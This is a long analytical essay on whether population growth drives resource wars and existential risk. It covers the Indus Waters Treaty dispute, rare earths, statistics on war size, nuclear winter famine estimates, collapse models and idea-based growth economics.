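Water should be a better test than oil of whether scarcity leads to war, because countries can buy oil from many sellers but a country downstream on a river has only one supply. Meierding reports that the geographer Aaron Wolf found no wars over water between 1918 and 1994, and only seven skirmishes. Wolf and his colleagues later counted dealings between states over shared rivers in the second half of the twentieth century and found more than twice as many cooperative events as hostile ones.

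*Scientists’ warning* (Greguš, 2026) cites a much larger count of almost 2,000 recorded conflicts in which water was a trigger, a weapon or a casualty. That total includes wars fought for other reasons in which an army bombed a dam, so it doesn't measure how often water shortages cause wars.

Predictions of water wars have a poor record so far. In 1980 the Egyptian minister Boutros Boutros-Ghali warned that the next war in his region would be over the Nile. Egypt's population has more than doubled since then, and Egypt has quarrelled bitterly with Ethiopia over a huge dam upstream, but the two countries have not gone to war over it. Invading an upstream country is difficult, and an army that destroyed a large dam could flood its own country. Upstream countries often want something in return for water, such as money, electricity or access to ports, so a deal is usually possible.

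### India, Pakistan and the Indus

The most dangerous dispute over a river is between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India three eastern rivers and Pakistan three western ones. It also gave India limited rights to irrigate and generate power on the western rivers. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), a newsletter article, puts the shares at about 33 million acre-feet a year for India and 135 million for Pakistan. The treaty stayed in force through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999.

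Pakistan's population has grown more than fivefold since 1960, so its water per person under the Indus Waters Treaty has fallen by at least four-fifths. If population pressure on a shared river led to war, the Indus is one of the places where we would most expect it. But the treaty broke down over terrorism rather than water. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day, India put the treaty "in abeyance". Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) quotes India's demand that Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" give up its support for cross-border terrorism before India restores the treaty. In May the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for several days.

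Water did not cause that fighting. India suspended the treaty to punish Pakistan, and The Week's opinion article *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) calls the decision more a signal about terrorism than a water dispute. The article also mentions that India wants to make better use of the western rivers, so water was probably a secondary motive for the suspension.

However, the suspension has made a bad relationship worse. India has stopped sharing data on floods and river flow, and has flushed silt from its reservoirs without warning. Pakistan says it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pakistan accused India of trying to "weaponise water" because India was going ahead with a tunnel from the Chenab, one of Pakistan's rivers, to the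 Beas, one of India's.

On 31 August 2026, an arbitration panel in The Hague ruled that India must honour its water-sharing treaty with Pakistan. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that the panel also limited how much concrete India may pour at its Ratle hydroelectric plant. The limit lasts until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the plant's design, a ruling expected in July 2027. India rejects the panel's authority. The two countries argued about water again at the UN Security Council on 18 November, and two days later India said its position had not changed.

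India cannot yet change the flow much. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that without new reservoirs India can use little more of the western rivers. The planned tunnel would divert about 1.9 million acre-feet a year, or 1.4 per cent of Pakistan's share. King's Global Affairs' *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (2026) reports water expert Naho Mirumachi's view that stopping the rivers would take a huge, costly and lengthy effort.

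The timing of river flows is a more immediate danger than their volume. India could do more harm by holding back a river for a few days at sowing time than by diverting a small amount over the year. Without shared data, Pakistan might also mistake a natural flood for a deliberate one. People on social media have already blamed floods on India flushing its reservoirs, a claim Pakistan's own water authority denied. Population growth adds to the risk because Pakistan, with 250 million people, has more to lose from such a mistake than it would have had in 1960. I expect this to matter less than Kashmir or terrorism, the two issues that have repeatedly brought these countries close to war.

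India is itself downstream of China, which is building a $178 billion dam on the river that becomes the Brahmaputra. According to King's Global Affairs, China has not shared hydrological data on the project with India since June 2023 and refused another request in August 2026. China's population is shrinking, so population growth cannot explain why it wants the dam's electricity.

### Critical minerals

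The clearest case of great powers competing for a resource is now rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers abroad had to stop production lines. China announced wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met. In February 2026 the United States announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion.

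Population growth has almost nothing to do with the shortage, which comes from China's control of refining. The ores themselves are fairly common. So far the threatened countries have paid for stockpiles, new mines and refineries, which are far cheaper than a war.

An embargo that cripples a rival's army or industry could still persuade its leaders to fight while they can, as in 1941. Meierding warns of a slower version, in which governments that expect resource wars hoard supplies and restrict trade. This makes it harder for their rivals to buy what they need, which makes such wars more likely.

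### Where populations are growing and who could fight

Greguš lists resource-driven wars among the dangers of population growth, but the growth he describes is mostly far from the great powers. On the UN figures he quotes, Nigeria will have 477 million people by 2100, more than the United States, but it has no rivalry with any nuclear state. The UN's medium scenario gives a very different picture for the pairs of nuclear states most likely to fight each other:

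| Rivals | Expected population change by the mid-2050s |
|---|---|
| United States and China | United States up by about a tenth, China down by about a seventh |
| United States and Russia | United States up by about a tenth, Russia down |
| China and India | China down by about a seventh, India up by about a sixth |
| India and Pakistan | India up by about a sixth, Pakistan up by about half |

India and Pakistan are the only pair in which both populations are growing. In the other three pairs, scarcity due to population growth is unlikely to be a major cause of war, particularly since the United States and Russia export food and energy.

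Civil wars in countries with growing populations could still draw in nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union armed opposing sides in many such wars, including those in Angola and Afghanistan, but none of them led to open war between the superpowers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Cold War is only one case.

Some researchers expect ageing to make the major powers more peaceful. The political scientist Mark Haas called this a "geriatric peace" in 2007. He argued that pensions and health care would take a growing share of government budgets, while armies would compete with employers for fewer young workers. Families with only one child may also be less willing to risk losing that child in a war. Some of the evidence on youth bulges and civil conflict is consistent with this view.

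That evidence comes mostly from poor countries, and it may not apply to a decision by a few leaders in Moscow or Beijing. Russia's population was already falling, and its median age was about 40, when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Drones reduce the need for soldiers, and a nuclear missile force needs very few. A government that expects its workforce and army to shrink might fight sooner, before a rival gains too much of an advantage.

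German leaders reasoned similarly before 1914. They feared Russia's larger and faster-growing population, along with its new railways and factories, and some of them wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. In that case, population growth contributed to a great-power war by changing the balance of power, without making food or land scarcer for either side. Among today's nuclear rivals, China and Russia have shrinking populations, which could give their leaders the same fear of waiting too long.

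## How a war or collapse could become existential

The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, but within a few years of each one the world's population was larger than before it began. A third world war would have to do far more damage to become an existential catastrophe. In the most direct sequence:

1. A war begins between major powers, or draws them in.
2. It grows into one of the largest wars in history.
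3. The combatants use nuclear or biological weapons.
4. Food supplies fail across most of the world.
5. The survivors never recover.

Most wars end long before the third step. War could also add to existential risk indirectly, by leaving governments less able to deal with other dangers. Some writers fear a slow collapse without a large war.

### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

Tall adults are seldom twice the height of short ones, but the deadliest wars kill thousands of times as many people as ordinary wars. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes roughly follow a power law:

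share of these wars with at least *x* deaths = (*x* ÷ 7,061)^(−0.53)

A war ten times as large is then about 3.4 times as rare, because 10^0.53 is 3.4.

| Battle deaths | Share of wars with 10,000 or more deaths that get this large |
|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 30% |
| 1 million or more | 9% |
| 10 million or more | 2.6% |

Under this rule, half of the wars that reach any given size go on to at least 3.7 times that size. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has an even chance of killing at least 37,000, and one that has killed a million has an even chance of killing at least 3.7 million. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that we expect an older person to have fewer years left to live, but should expect a larger war to cause more further deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) acknowledges that researchers still have no general explanation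 of why some wars escalate and others don't.

The number of wars is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Each additional war between states has a small chance of becoming enormous. Civil wars were about three times as common as wars between states over the same period, but Clauset notes that they tend to be smaller and relatively few become very large. Scarcity seems most likely to cause civil wars, so it mostly adds conflicts with little chance of growing into a world war.

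### Whether large wars have become rarer

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined, based partly on the share of the world's population that dies in war each year. PoliSciData, which publishes teaching material on political statistics, describes a study that supports him, using revised figures for 1900 to 2002. The risk of dying in battle fell substantially after the Second World War, and again after the Cold War.

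Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 could be luck. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter in his data, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, keeping the real dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The calm would have to last roughly another century before researchers could distinguish it from luck by statistics alone. Clauset told Nautilus that they might be able to do so sooner with a model that included who fought and why.

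If the risk of war has not changed over time, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century. That figure relies heavily on wars fought before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear deterrence may have made such wars less likely while making the worst of them far deadlier, and a model based on past wars cannot measure either effect well.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further, to 565 conflicts since the year 1. The sizes vary so much that their average appears to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They dealt with this by stretching the scale near the limit. If *H* is the world's population and *y* the number killed, the stretched number is approximately

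*z* = −*H* × ln(1 − *y* ÷ *H*)

Cirillo and Taleb converted war deaths to a scale with no upper limit so that they could apply the usual methods for heavy tails, then converted the answer back. With a world population of 7.2 billion, a war that kills 73 million has almost the same value on both scales. One that kills 3.6 billion has a value of 5 billion on the new scale, and one that kills everybody has an infinite value. They estimate that the true average size of a war is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to contain enough of the largest wars. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years.

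Death tolls for older wars are uncertain. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but that figure may be ten times too high, because the fall in the tax census could partly reflect a shortage of officials to count people. Even if such figures are accurate, the deadliest conflict relative to world population, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 per cent of humanity, and the Second World War killed about 3 per cent. Any estimate of the chance that a war kills most of the world's people therefore extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

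Braumoeller also compared the number of conflicts with the number of opportunities for them, since more countries mean more pairs that could fight. Excluding jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). He found no decline in how deadly wars are once they start, whether he counted total deaths or deaths relative to the combatants' or the world's population. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he concluded that any apparent decline is within the normal range of variation.

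The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pinker's yearly death rate measures how dangerous war has been for an average person, and recent decades have been good by that measure. Assessing existential risk requires estimating the chance of a single enormous war, and a few quiet decades are little evidence about that. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law, even when the conflicts are between the same two countries. This suggests that two countries that have just fought are more likely to fight again soon than two that have been at peace for generations.

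Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that the number and size of wars stayed so stable while so much else changed. Between 1823 and 2003, the world's population grew from about 1 billion to more than 6 billion. If population growth strongly increased the number or size of wars between states, Clauset's data would probably show a rise. But better institutions might have offset that effect, and 95 wars are too few to reveal a small one.

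### More deaths but a smaller share

Population might still affect how many people a given war kills. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, compared societies ranging from small foraging and farming groups to modern states. They fitted power laws to three relationships:

| Relationship | Exponent | Effect of doubling the first quantity |
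|---|---|---|
| Population and size of army | 0.86 | Army 1.8 times as large |
| Size of army and deaths in a conflict | 1.18 | 2.3 times as many deaths |
| National population and deaths in the world wars | 0.82 | 1.8 times as many deaths |

When the exponent is below 1, a larger population suffers more deaths but loses a smaller share of its people. Suppose a country of 100 million loses 1 million in a world war. On these figures, a country of 200 million would lose about 1.77 million, or 0.88 per cent of its people instead of 1 per cent. Oka and colleagues conclude that the lower death rates of large states do not show that their people are more peaceful than those in small societies.

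The fall in the share of people killed is less certain than the rise in total deaths. The margin of error around 0.82 runs from 0.61 to 1.03, so the true exponent could be 1, meaning deaths rise in proportion to population. Multiplying the other two exponents also gives almost exactly 1. In 47 observations from smaller wars involving the United States and Britain, population had no detectable relationship with deaths.

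These are comparisons between countries, so they are only a rough guide to a world with more people. If the 0.82 exponent applied, another billion people would raise the deaths in a world war by about 10 per cent and lower the share of humanity killed by about 2 per cent. The extra deaths would be a terrible loss, but they would not make extinction more likely, because there would also be more survivors.

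Deaths probably rise faster than army size because large wars destroy the systems that feed civilians and keep them healthy. Oka and colleagues cite the war over Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria. About 150,000 people fought in it and around a million died, most of them civilians killed by hunger and disease.

### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could starve far more people than it killed directly. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires could carry some of it above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing what scientists call a nuclear winter. Colder, darker and drier growing seasons would ruin harvests even in countries that no missile had hit.

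The best-known estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. *Extinction of the human species* reports their headline results, more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Three of their scenarios show how much depends on the soot:

| Countries at war | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years |
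|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | About 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | About 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | About 5.3 billion |

India and Pakistan have fewer than 400 warheads between them, so they could not carry out the second scenario today. The team also assumed that international food trade stops. This is a reasonable worst case because governments often ban exports in a shortage, but some trade would probably survive a smaller war. The final column shows how many people the remaining food could not support if everyone else had enough to eat. Even after the largest war, more than a billion people would have food.

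The main dispute is about the amount of soot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists unknowns including how many cities the attackers hit, how much smoke the fires produce and how much of it reaches the upper atmosphere. These quantities are multiplied together, so if each were half as large as expected, the soot would fall from 150 million tonnes to about 19 million.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in detail and expected much less soot to form and rise high enough to last. Supporters of the larger estimates replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. Because nobody can settle the matter by experiment, researchers who plan for such a war use a wide range of estimates. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New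 Zealand, includes a case with no nuclear winter.

New Zealand is one of the places where large numbers of people are most likely to survive. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* uses estimates from Xia and colleagues in which the country's crop yields fall by about 8 per cent if 5 million tonnes of soot enter the atmosphere, and by 61 per cent if 150 million tonnes do. New Zealand normally exports most of the food it produces, so even the larger fall would not necessarily cause mass starvation. Losing imported fuel, fertiliser and machine parts might be a bigger problem.

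People could also eat foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods. But factories would have to produce them on a huge scale within months of a nuclear war.

A larger population would make this famine worse. If the remaining food could support 3 billion people, 63 per cent of today's 8.2 billion would go hungry, compared with 71 per cent of the 10.3 billion the United Nations expects at the peak. But the same number of people would survive in both cases, and humanity's recovery depends on them.

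### Whether the survivors would rebuild

According to *Extinction of the human species*, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A nuclear war would therefore become an existential catastrophe mainly if the survivors could not restore an advanced civilisation.

In podcast episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Toby Ord argued that survivors of a collapse could probably rebuild a modern economy. Wiblin had suggested that a world limited to a billion people might have too few specialists to make microprocessors, and so remain stuck. Ord replied that the world had about a billion people when industrialisation was beginning, and that survivors would start with far more knowledge and could take centuries if necessary. He accepted that the argument fails for a small enough group, since ten people could never do it.

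Survivors would also have books, tools and plenty of refined metal in ruined cities. But they would have less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrial societies did, because people have already burned much of it. A larger population uses up those fuels sooner, so population growth might make recovery a little harder even if it had no effect on war.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) question a different part of the case for recovery in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* Many writers assume that after any disaster short of extinction, the population eventually returns to the level it would otherwise have reached. Alexandrie and Eden checked this against three standard models of how many children people have. The table shows what happens if half the world's people die but their farms and factories survive:

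| Model | What determines family size | Long-run population |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Ideas about the right number of children | Stays half as large as it would have been |
| Malthusian | Income, which depends on limited natural resources | Returns to its old level |
| Barro–Becker | Parents' wealth and the wages they give up to raise children | Ends up less than half as large |

In Alexandrie and Eden's calculation, if a disaster kills more than about 13 per cent of people, the eventual loss of population is proportionally larger than the initial one. Fewer workers share the same number of machines, so wages rise and parents lose more pay for each hour they spend with a child, which discourages them from having children. Parents are also wealthier, which encourages them to have more, but the effect of lost pay becomes stronger as the disaster gets larger. Alexandrie and Eden offer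 this only as an example of what could happen.

A nuclear war would destroy factories as well as people. If it destroyed half of each, each surviving worker would have as much equipment as before, so wages and family sizes would stay the same. The population would remain half as large as it would have been without the war. This follows without calculating costs and wages, but it assumes that natural resources do not limit the economy.

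Alexandrie and Eden show that a rebound is not guaranteed. But a population that stays half as large might still achieve most of what a larger one could. Arden Koehler suggested in the same podcast that a world with a permanently smaller population might lose part of its potential. Ord replied that if it lost half, the disaster would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. People who value every future life equally have more reason to accept that comparison than people who care mainly about what humanity achieves.

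The models with no rebound also describe families who earn wages and follow modern ideas about family size. After a complete economic collapse, most survivors might be farmers with plenty of empty land, as Europeans were after the Black Death. Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover. The Malthusian model describes such a world better, so recovery seems more likely than not if several hundred million people survive. Researchers have little evidence on any of this. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, sorted the field's publications into ten clusters, including one on food security after global disasters but none specifically on nuclear war.

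### How war adds to other dangers

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from great-power war is based mostly on the war's indirect effects. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and attributes a tenth of it to such wars, which is about one chance in 60. He argues that the risk would fall without them because governments would cooperate better on international problems and build fewer weapons. His estimate is a judgement, not the result of a model or statistical data.

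Nuclear war accounts for little of that tenth, because Ord puts its existential risk at only about 1 in 1,000. More than nine-tenths of the danger he attributes to great-power war must therefore come through something else. The largest risks on his list are artificial intelligence that escapes human control, at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30. Rival governments may rush to develop a dangerous technology first, and may reject safety rules they can't trust each other to follow.

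History has examples of both problems. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". By the end of 1942 he was running the first reactor, in a project the American government paid for because it feared a German bomb. Some scientists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they thought it very unlikely and went ahead. Japan started its biological weapons programme partly because of a treaty against such weapons. The programme's founders reasoned that Western governments would only ban something effective.

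Fear of war can also lead to cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when slow messages had nearly made the crisis worse. But it is dangerous to rely on crises to prompt cooperation, because this one brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

If Ord is right about that tenth, then *c*, which measures how much existential risk responds to conflict in the pathway's formula, is about 0.1 for this kind of war. It must be far smaller for civil wars, because most of them have little effect on relations between the major powers.

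Ord's total may be too high. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised his estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics, and other researchers consider extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely. If the total were one in 100, a tenth of it would be one in 1,000. The share could also be larger than a tenth if agreements between the great powers are essential for controlling new technology, or smaller if companies or governments would take the same risks in a peaceful world.

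### Collapse without a large war

Kuhlemann worries more about shortages that build up slowly than about sudden disasters. The best-known model of such a collapse is HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014. It extends a model that biologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. It follows four quantities:

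| Quantity | Change each year |
|---|---|
| Commoners, *x*_C | (*β* − *α*_C) × *x*_C |
| Elites, *x*_E | (*β* − *α*_E) × *x*_E |
| Nature, *y* | *γ* × *y* × (*λ* − *y*) − *δ* × *x*_C × *y* |
| Stored wealth, *w* | *δ* × *x*_C × *y* − *C*_C − *C*_E |

Here *β* is the birth rate and *α* the death rate of each group. Nature regrows at a speed set by *γ*, up to a maximum of *λ*. Only commoners work, and *δ* is how much of nature each one extracts. *C* is what each group consumes, and an elite person may consume many times as much as a commoner. In the published examples, the birth rate is 3 per cent a year, while the death rate rises from 1 per cent when food is plentiful to 7 per cent when it runs out.

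Stored wealth makes a collapse possible. While people can live on their stores, the population can keep growing after natural resources have begun to decline. By the time the stores run out, there are far more people than the remaining resources can feed. In an unequal society, commoners starve before elites do, so the elites are the last to notice the problem.

Working harder or using better tools can reduce the population a society can sustain. With the published numbers and no elites, the model can sustain a population of at most 75,000, in its own units. Doubling each person's extraction rate from the level that allows this maximum lowers the sustainable population to 56,250, because people keep nature so depleted that it regrows more slowly. In a published run at 5.5 times that level, the whole society collapses and never recovers.

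Its authors call HANDY a thought experiment, and its assumptions make it a poor forecast for today's world. The birth rate never changes, whereas real birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. Nobody in the model invents anything, changes crops, passes a law or trades with a neighbour. The model treats all of nature as a single stock, so a society that runs short of wood cannot switch to coal. It shows clearly how stores can hide a shortage, but the collapse depends on people never responding to the shortage.

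The historical collapses that motivated HANDY were regional. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, but the eastern half lasted until 1453. Maya cities in the southern lowlands emptied during the ninth century while some in the north continued to grow, and millions of Maya people live in the region today. These societies produced most of their own food, so a failed harvest or a civil war in one had little effect on people a thousand kilometres away. Many people who left a failing city could find land or work elsewhere.

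Modern trade makes a regional collapse less likely, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food abroad. It also allows some failures to spread, since most cities now depend on distant supplies of food, fuel and machine parts. A worldwide collapse is therefore more conceivable than it was in Roman times. But soil erosion and falling water tables develop over decades and at different speeds in different countries, which gives people time to move or change how they farm. *Extinction of the human species* calls a direct route from resource depletion to extinction implausible, but predicts that depletion will make civilisation less able to withstand other shocks.

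## How extra people could lower the risk

A larger population has more people to develop vaccines, negotiate arms treaties and pay for both. So even if the pathway is real, population growth could lower existential risk overall. In the invented example from the first section, the pathway raised existential risk by 0.2 per cent. If the same extra people lowered it by 0.3 per cent in other ways, the risk would fall by a net 0.1 per cent.

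### Ideas that everyone can use

Ord compares a hammer with a recorded song. Somebody has to make every hammer, and each one serves a single user. A song also takes a lot of work to write and record, but copies cost almost nothing and billions of people can enjoy it. He calls things like songs information goods, a category that also includes scientific discoveries, inventions, software and new kinds of policy. They become more valuable as more people can access and benefit from them.

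In the 2021 talk *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Stanford economist Jones noted that only one person can use a given barrel of oil, but everyone can use the invention of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. Suppose every million people come up with one useful idea a year, and each idea is worth $1 to everybody. In a world of 10 million people, each person gains $10 a year, and with 20 million, each gains $20. If the 10 million were instead sharing $100 million worth of oil, doubling their number would cut each share from $10 to $5.

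Ord doubts that twice as many people would produce twice as much value. Some ideas are useful only locally, and researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. But he expects larger markets to help, because a product that interests one person in a million may be worth developing only if the population is large enough.

### Jones's model of a shrinking population

Jones (2022), in an article also called *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to living standards if the number of people falls. His main equation describes how fast knowledge grows:

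growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The stock of knowledge, which in the simplest version also equals income per person |
| *N* | The number of people |
| *α* | How productive people are at finding ideas |
| *λ* | 1 if twice as many people find twice as many ideas, lower if they duplicate one another's work |
| *β* | How quickly new ideas become harder to find |

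Case studies of research suggest that *β* is about 3 if *λ* is 1, or about 2 if *λ* is 0.75. If *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1, a society that has doubled its income needs eight times as many people to keep growing at the same rate.

If population shrinks at a rate *η* for ever, and income per person is now growing at a rate *g*, income eventually levels off at

(1 + *β* × *g* ÷ (*λ* × *η*))^(1/*β*)

times its present level. With *g* and *η* both at 1 per cent, people end up only 60 to 90 per cent richer than today. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

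The equation also allows a comparison with other population paths. The table uses the first pair of values and starts with growth of 1 per cent.

| Population | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.2 | Rises without limit |
| Grows 0.5% a year | 1.7 | 2.8 | Rises without limit |

A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year never gets richer than one that stays at today's size does in its first century. The shrinking population will live, in total, only as many person-years as the constant one lives in those 100 years, so it will have the same number of ideas.

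Nobody becomes poorer in this model, because people never forget anything. Jones shows that if they did, living standards would fall as the population shrank. He mentions Tasmania, whose people lost technology over thousands of years, and Flinders Island, where a small population died out. The economist Michael Kremer, who first used these examples, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

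Waiting too long to encourage births could also make population decline permanent. In a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have, a government can restore growth if it acts early. But once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 per cent a year, each extra person's ideas add so little that even the best policy lets the population dwindle.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how another billion people would affect incomes. If the population is otherwise constant, 12 per cent more people would make everyone about 2.3 per cent richer after fifty years of work, and nearly 4 per cent richer in the very long run. On Kuruc's figures, sharing natural resources with them would make everyone about 0.6 per cent poorer. The average person would therefore probably gain more from the extra people's ideas than they would lose by sharing resources, but a farmer in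 Niger would benefit little if her land runs short long before those ideas reach her.

### Schools and laboratories matter too

The calculation assumes that the extra billion people are as likely as anyone else to discover something. Most of them will live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people can now become researchers. A country of 200 million where one person in 10,000 does research has 20,000 researchers. Raising the share to one in 1,000 would give it 200,000. Without that change, it would need a population of 2 billion to have as many.

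For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. It also reports his estimate that temporary changes, such as longer schooling, account for about 1.7 percentage points of the American economy's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s. These changes can't continue for ever, so population matters more over centuries than over the next few decades.

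A smaller population might produce more ideas if parents with fewer children educated each of them better. If families halved in size and each child became three times as likely to do research, the next generation would have 50% more researchers. Jones leaves this trade-off between family size and education out of his model.

Automated research further weakens the link between population and ideas. Jones accepts that artificial intelligence could keep living standards rising while the population falls, and AI systems already do some research. If machines did half of all research, 12 per cent more people would increase total research by only 6 per cent. The number of people would still matter wherever progress depended on human judgement or on experiments that only people could carry out.

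### The case against depopulation

Spears and Geruso, who found that population changes too slowly to affect warming much, also wrote the best-known case against a shrinking population, *After the Spike* (2025). In an interview with the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2025), they argue that the danger for humanity is too few people rather than too many. They define global depopulation as each generation being smaller than the one before. They do not demand large families or propose any particular policy.

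Their main argument is about ideas. One of their examples is kangaroo mother care, in which a mother keeps an underweight baby warm against her skin. Doctors in Colombia developed it in 1978, and it now saves babies in India whose parents have never heard of those doctors. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick share the worry about growth. In their abstract, in Marginal Revolution, they single out slow growth among the economic consequences of low fertility.

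Longtermists, who give great weight to the lives of future generations, often assume that humanity will have an enormous number of descendants if it avoids catastrophe. Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *With a Whimper* that there may not be many. *How do longtermists respond to “With a Whimper”*, a forum post about the chapter, gives their projection as just 30 billion future people. For example, if about 4 billion people are born in this generation and each later generation is 13 per cent smaller, all future births add up to 4 ÷ 0.13, or about 31 billion.

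They also argue that a small population would find it harder to afford large projects against existential risks. A defence system that cost $1 trillion would cost $100 each in a world of 10 billion people and $1,000 each in a world of 1 billion. The same applies to any protection whose cost does not depend on how many people it protects, such as tracking asteroids or designing a vaccine. Asteroids and other natural dangers add very little to the total risk, though. By one estimate, the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century. The argument therefore matters mainly for dangers that people create.

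*Depopulation and Longtermism*, an overview by one of the two authors, says no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf objects that the two authors dismiss the possibility that later generations will want something different, and calls this "sloppy futurism". The lack of a rebound in lifetime births is evidence for their view, but it covers only a few decades. A population of 10 billion that shrank by 1 per cent a year would take 230 years to fall to 1 billion, so about eight generations would have a chance to choose to have more children.

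Groups that favour a smaller population also reject the argument about ideas. Population Matters' *After the Spike* lists the claim that numbers of people drive innovation among the book's myths. It also stresses that many women and girls cannot choose freely whether to have children. Nater's *Population collapse?* (2025), written for the American group Population Connection, disputes that more people means a better life for all. "Myth" is too strong, because the number of people matters in most standard models of growth. But these groups could reasonably argue that sending girls to school both lowers birth rates and produces more inventors, so a country can have both.

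Spears and Geruso mostly compare a stable population with one that shrinks after the peak. Even if they are right that 10 billion people would be better than 2 billion in 2300, rapid growth in the Sahel over the next thirty years could still do harm.

### When faster growth makes the world safer

If people make more discoveries, they will make more dangerous ones too. Nobody could have started a nuclear war in 1900, and few people then could have altered a virus. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe.

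Some dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, last as long as the technology behind them exists. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If it takes 50 years to develop something safer, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the total is about 5 per cent. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it never ends.

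This works only if a safer stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could help to create one. In their simulation,

yearly risk = a constant × *A* × *x*²

where *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and *x* is the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, *x* halves and the yearly risk falls by half, since 2 × ¼ = ½.

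Whether people would choose this depends on how much they value extra consumption as they get richer. If doubling someone's consumption makes a further dollar worth less than half as much to them, the model's planner eventually spends enough on safety to give humanity a chance of surviving for good. If the dollar is still worth at least half as much, the risk falls too slowly or settles above zero, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that doubling consumption makes a further dollar worth about 35 per cent as much, a typical figure in economics. Yearly risk then rises before it falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

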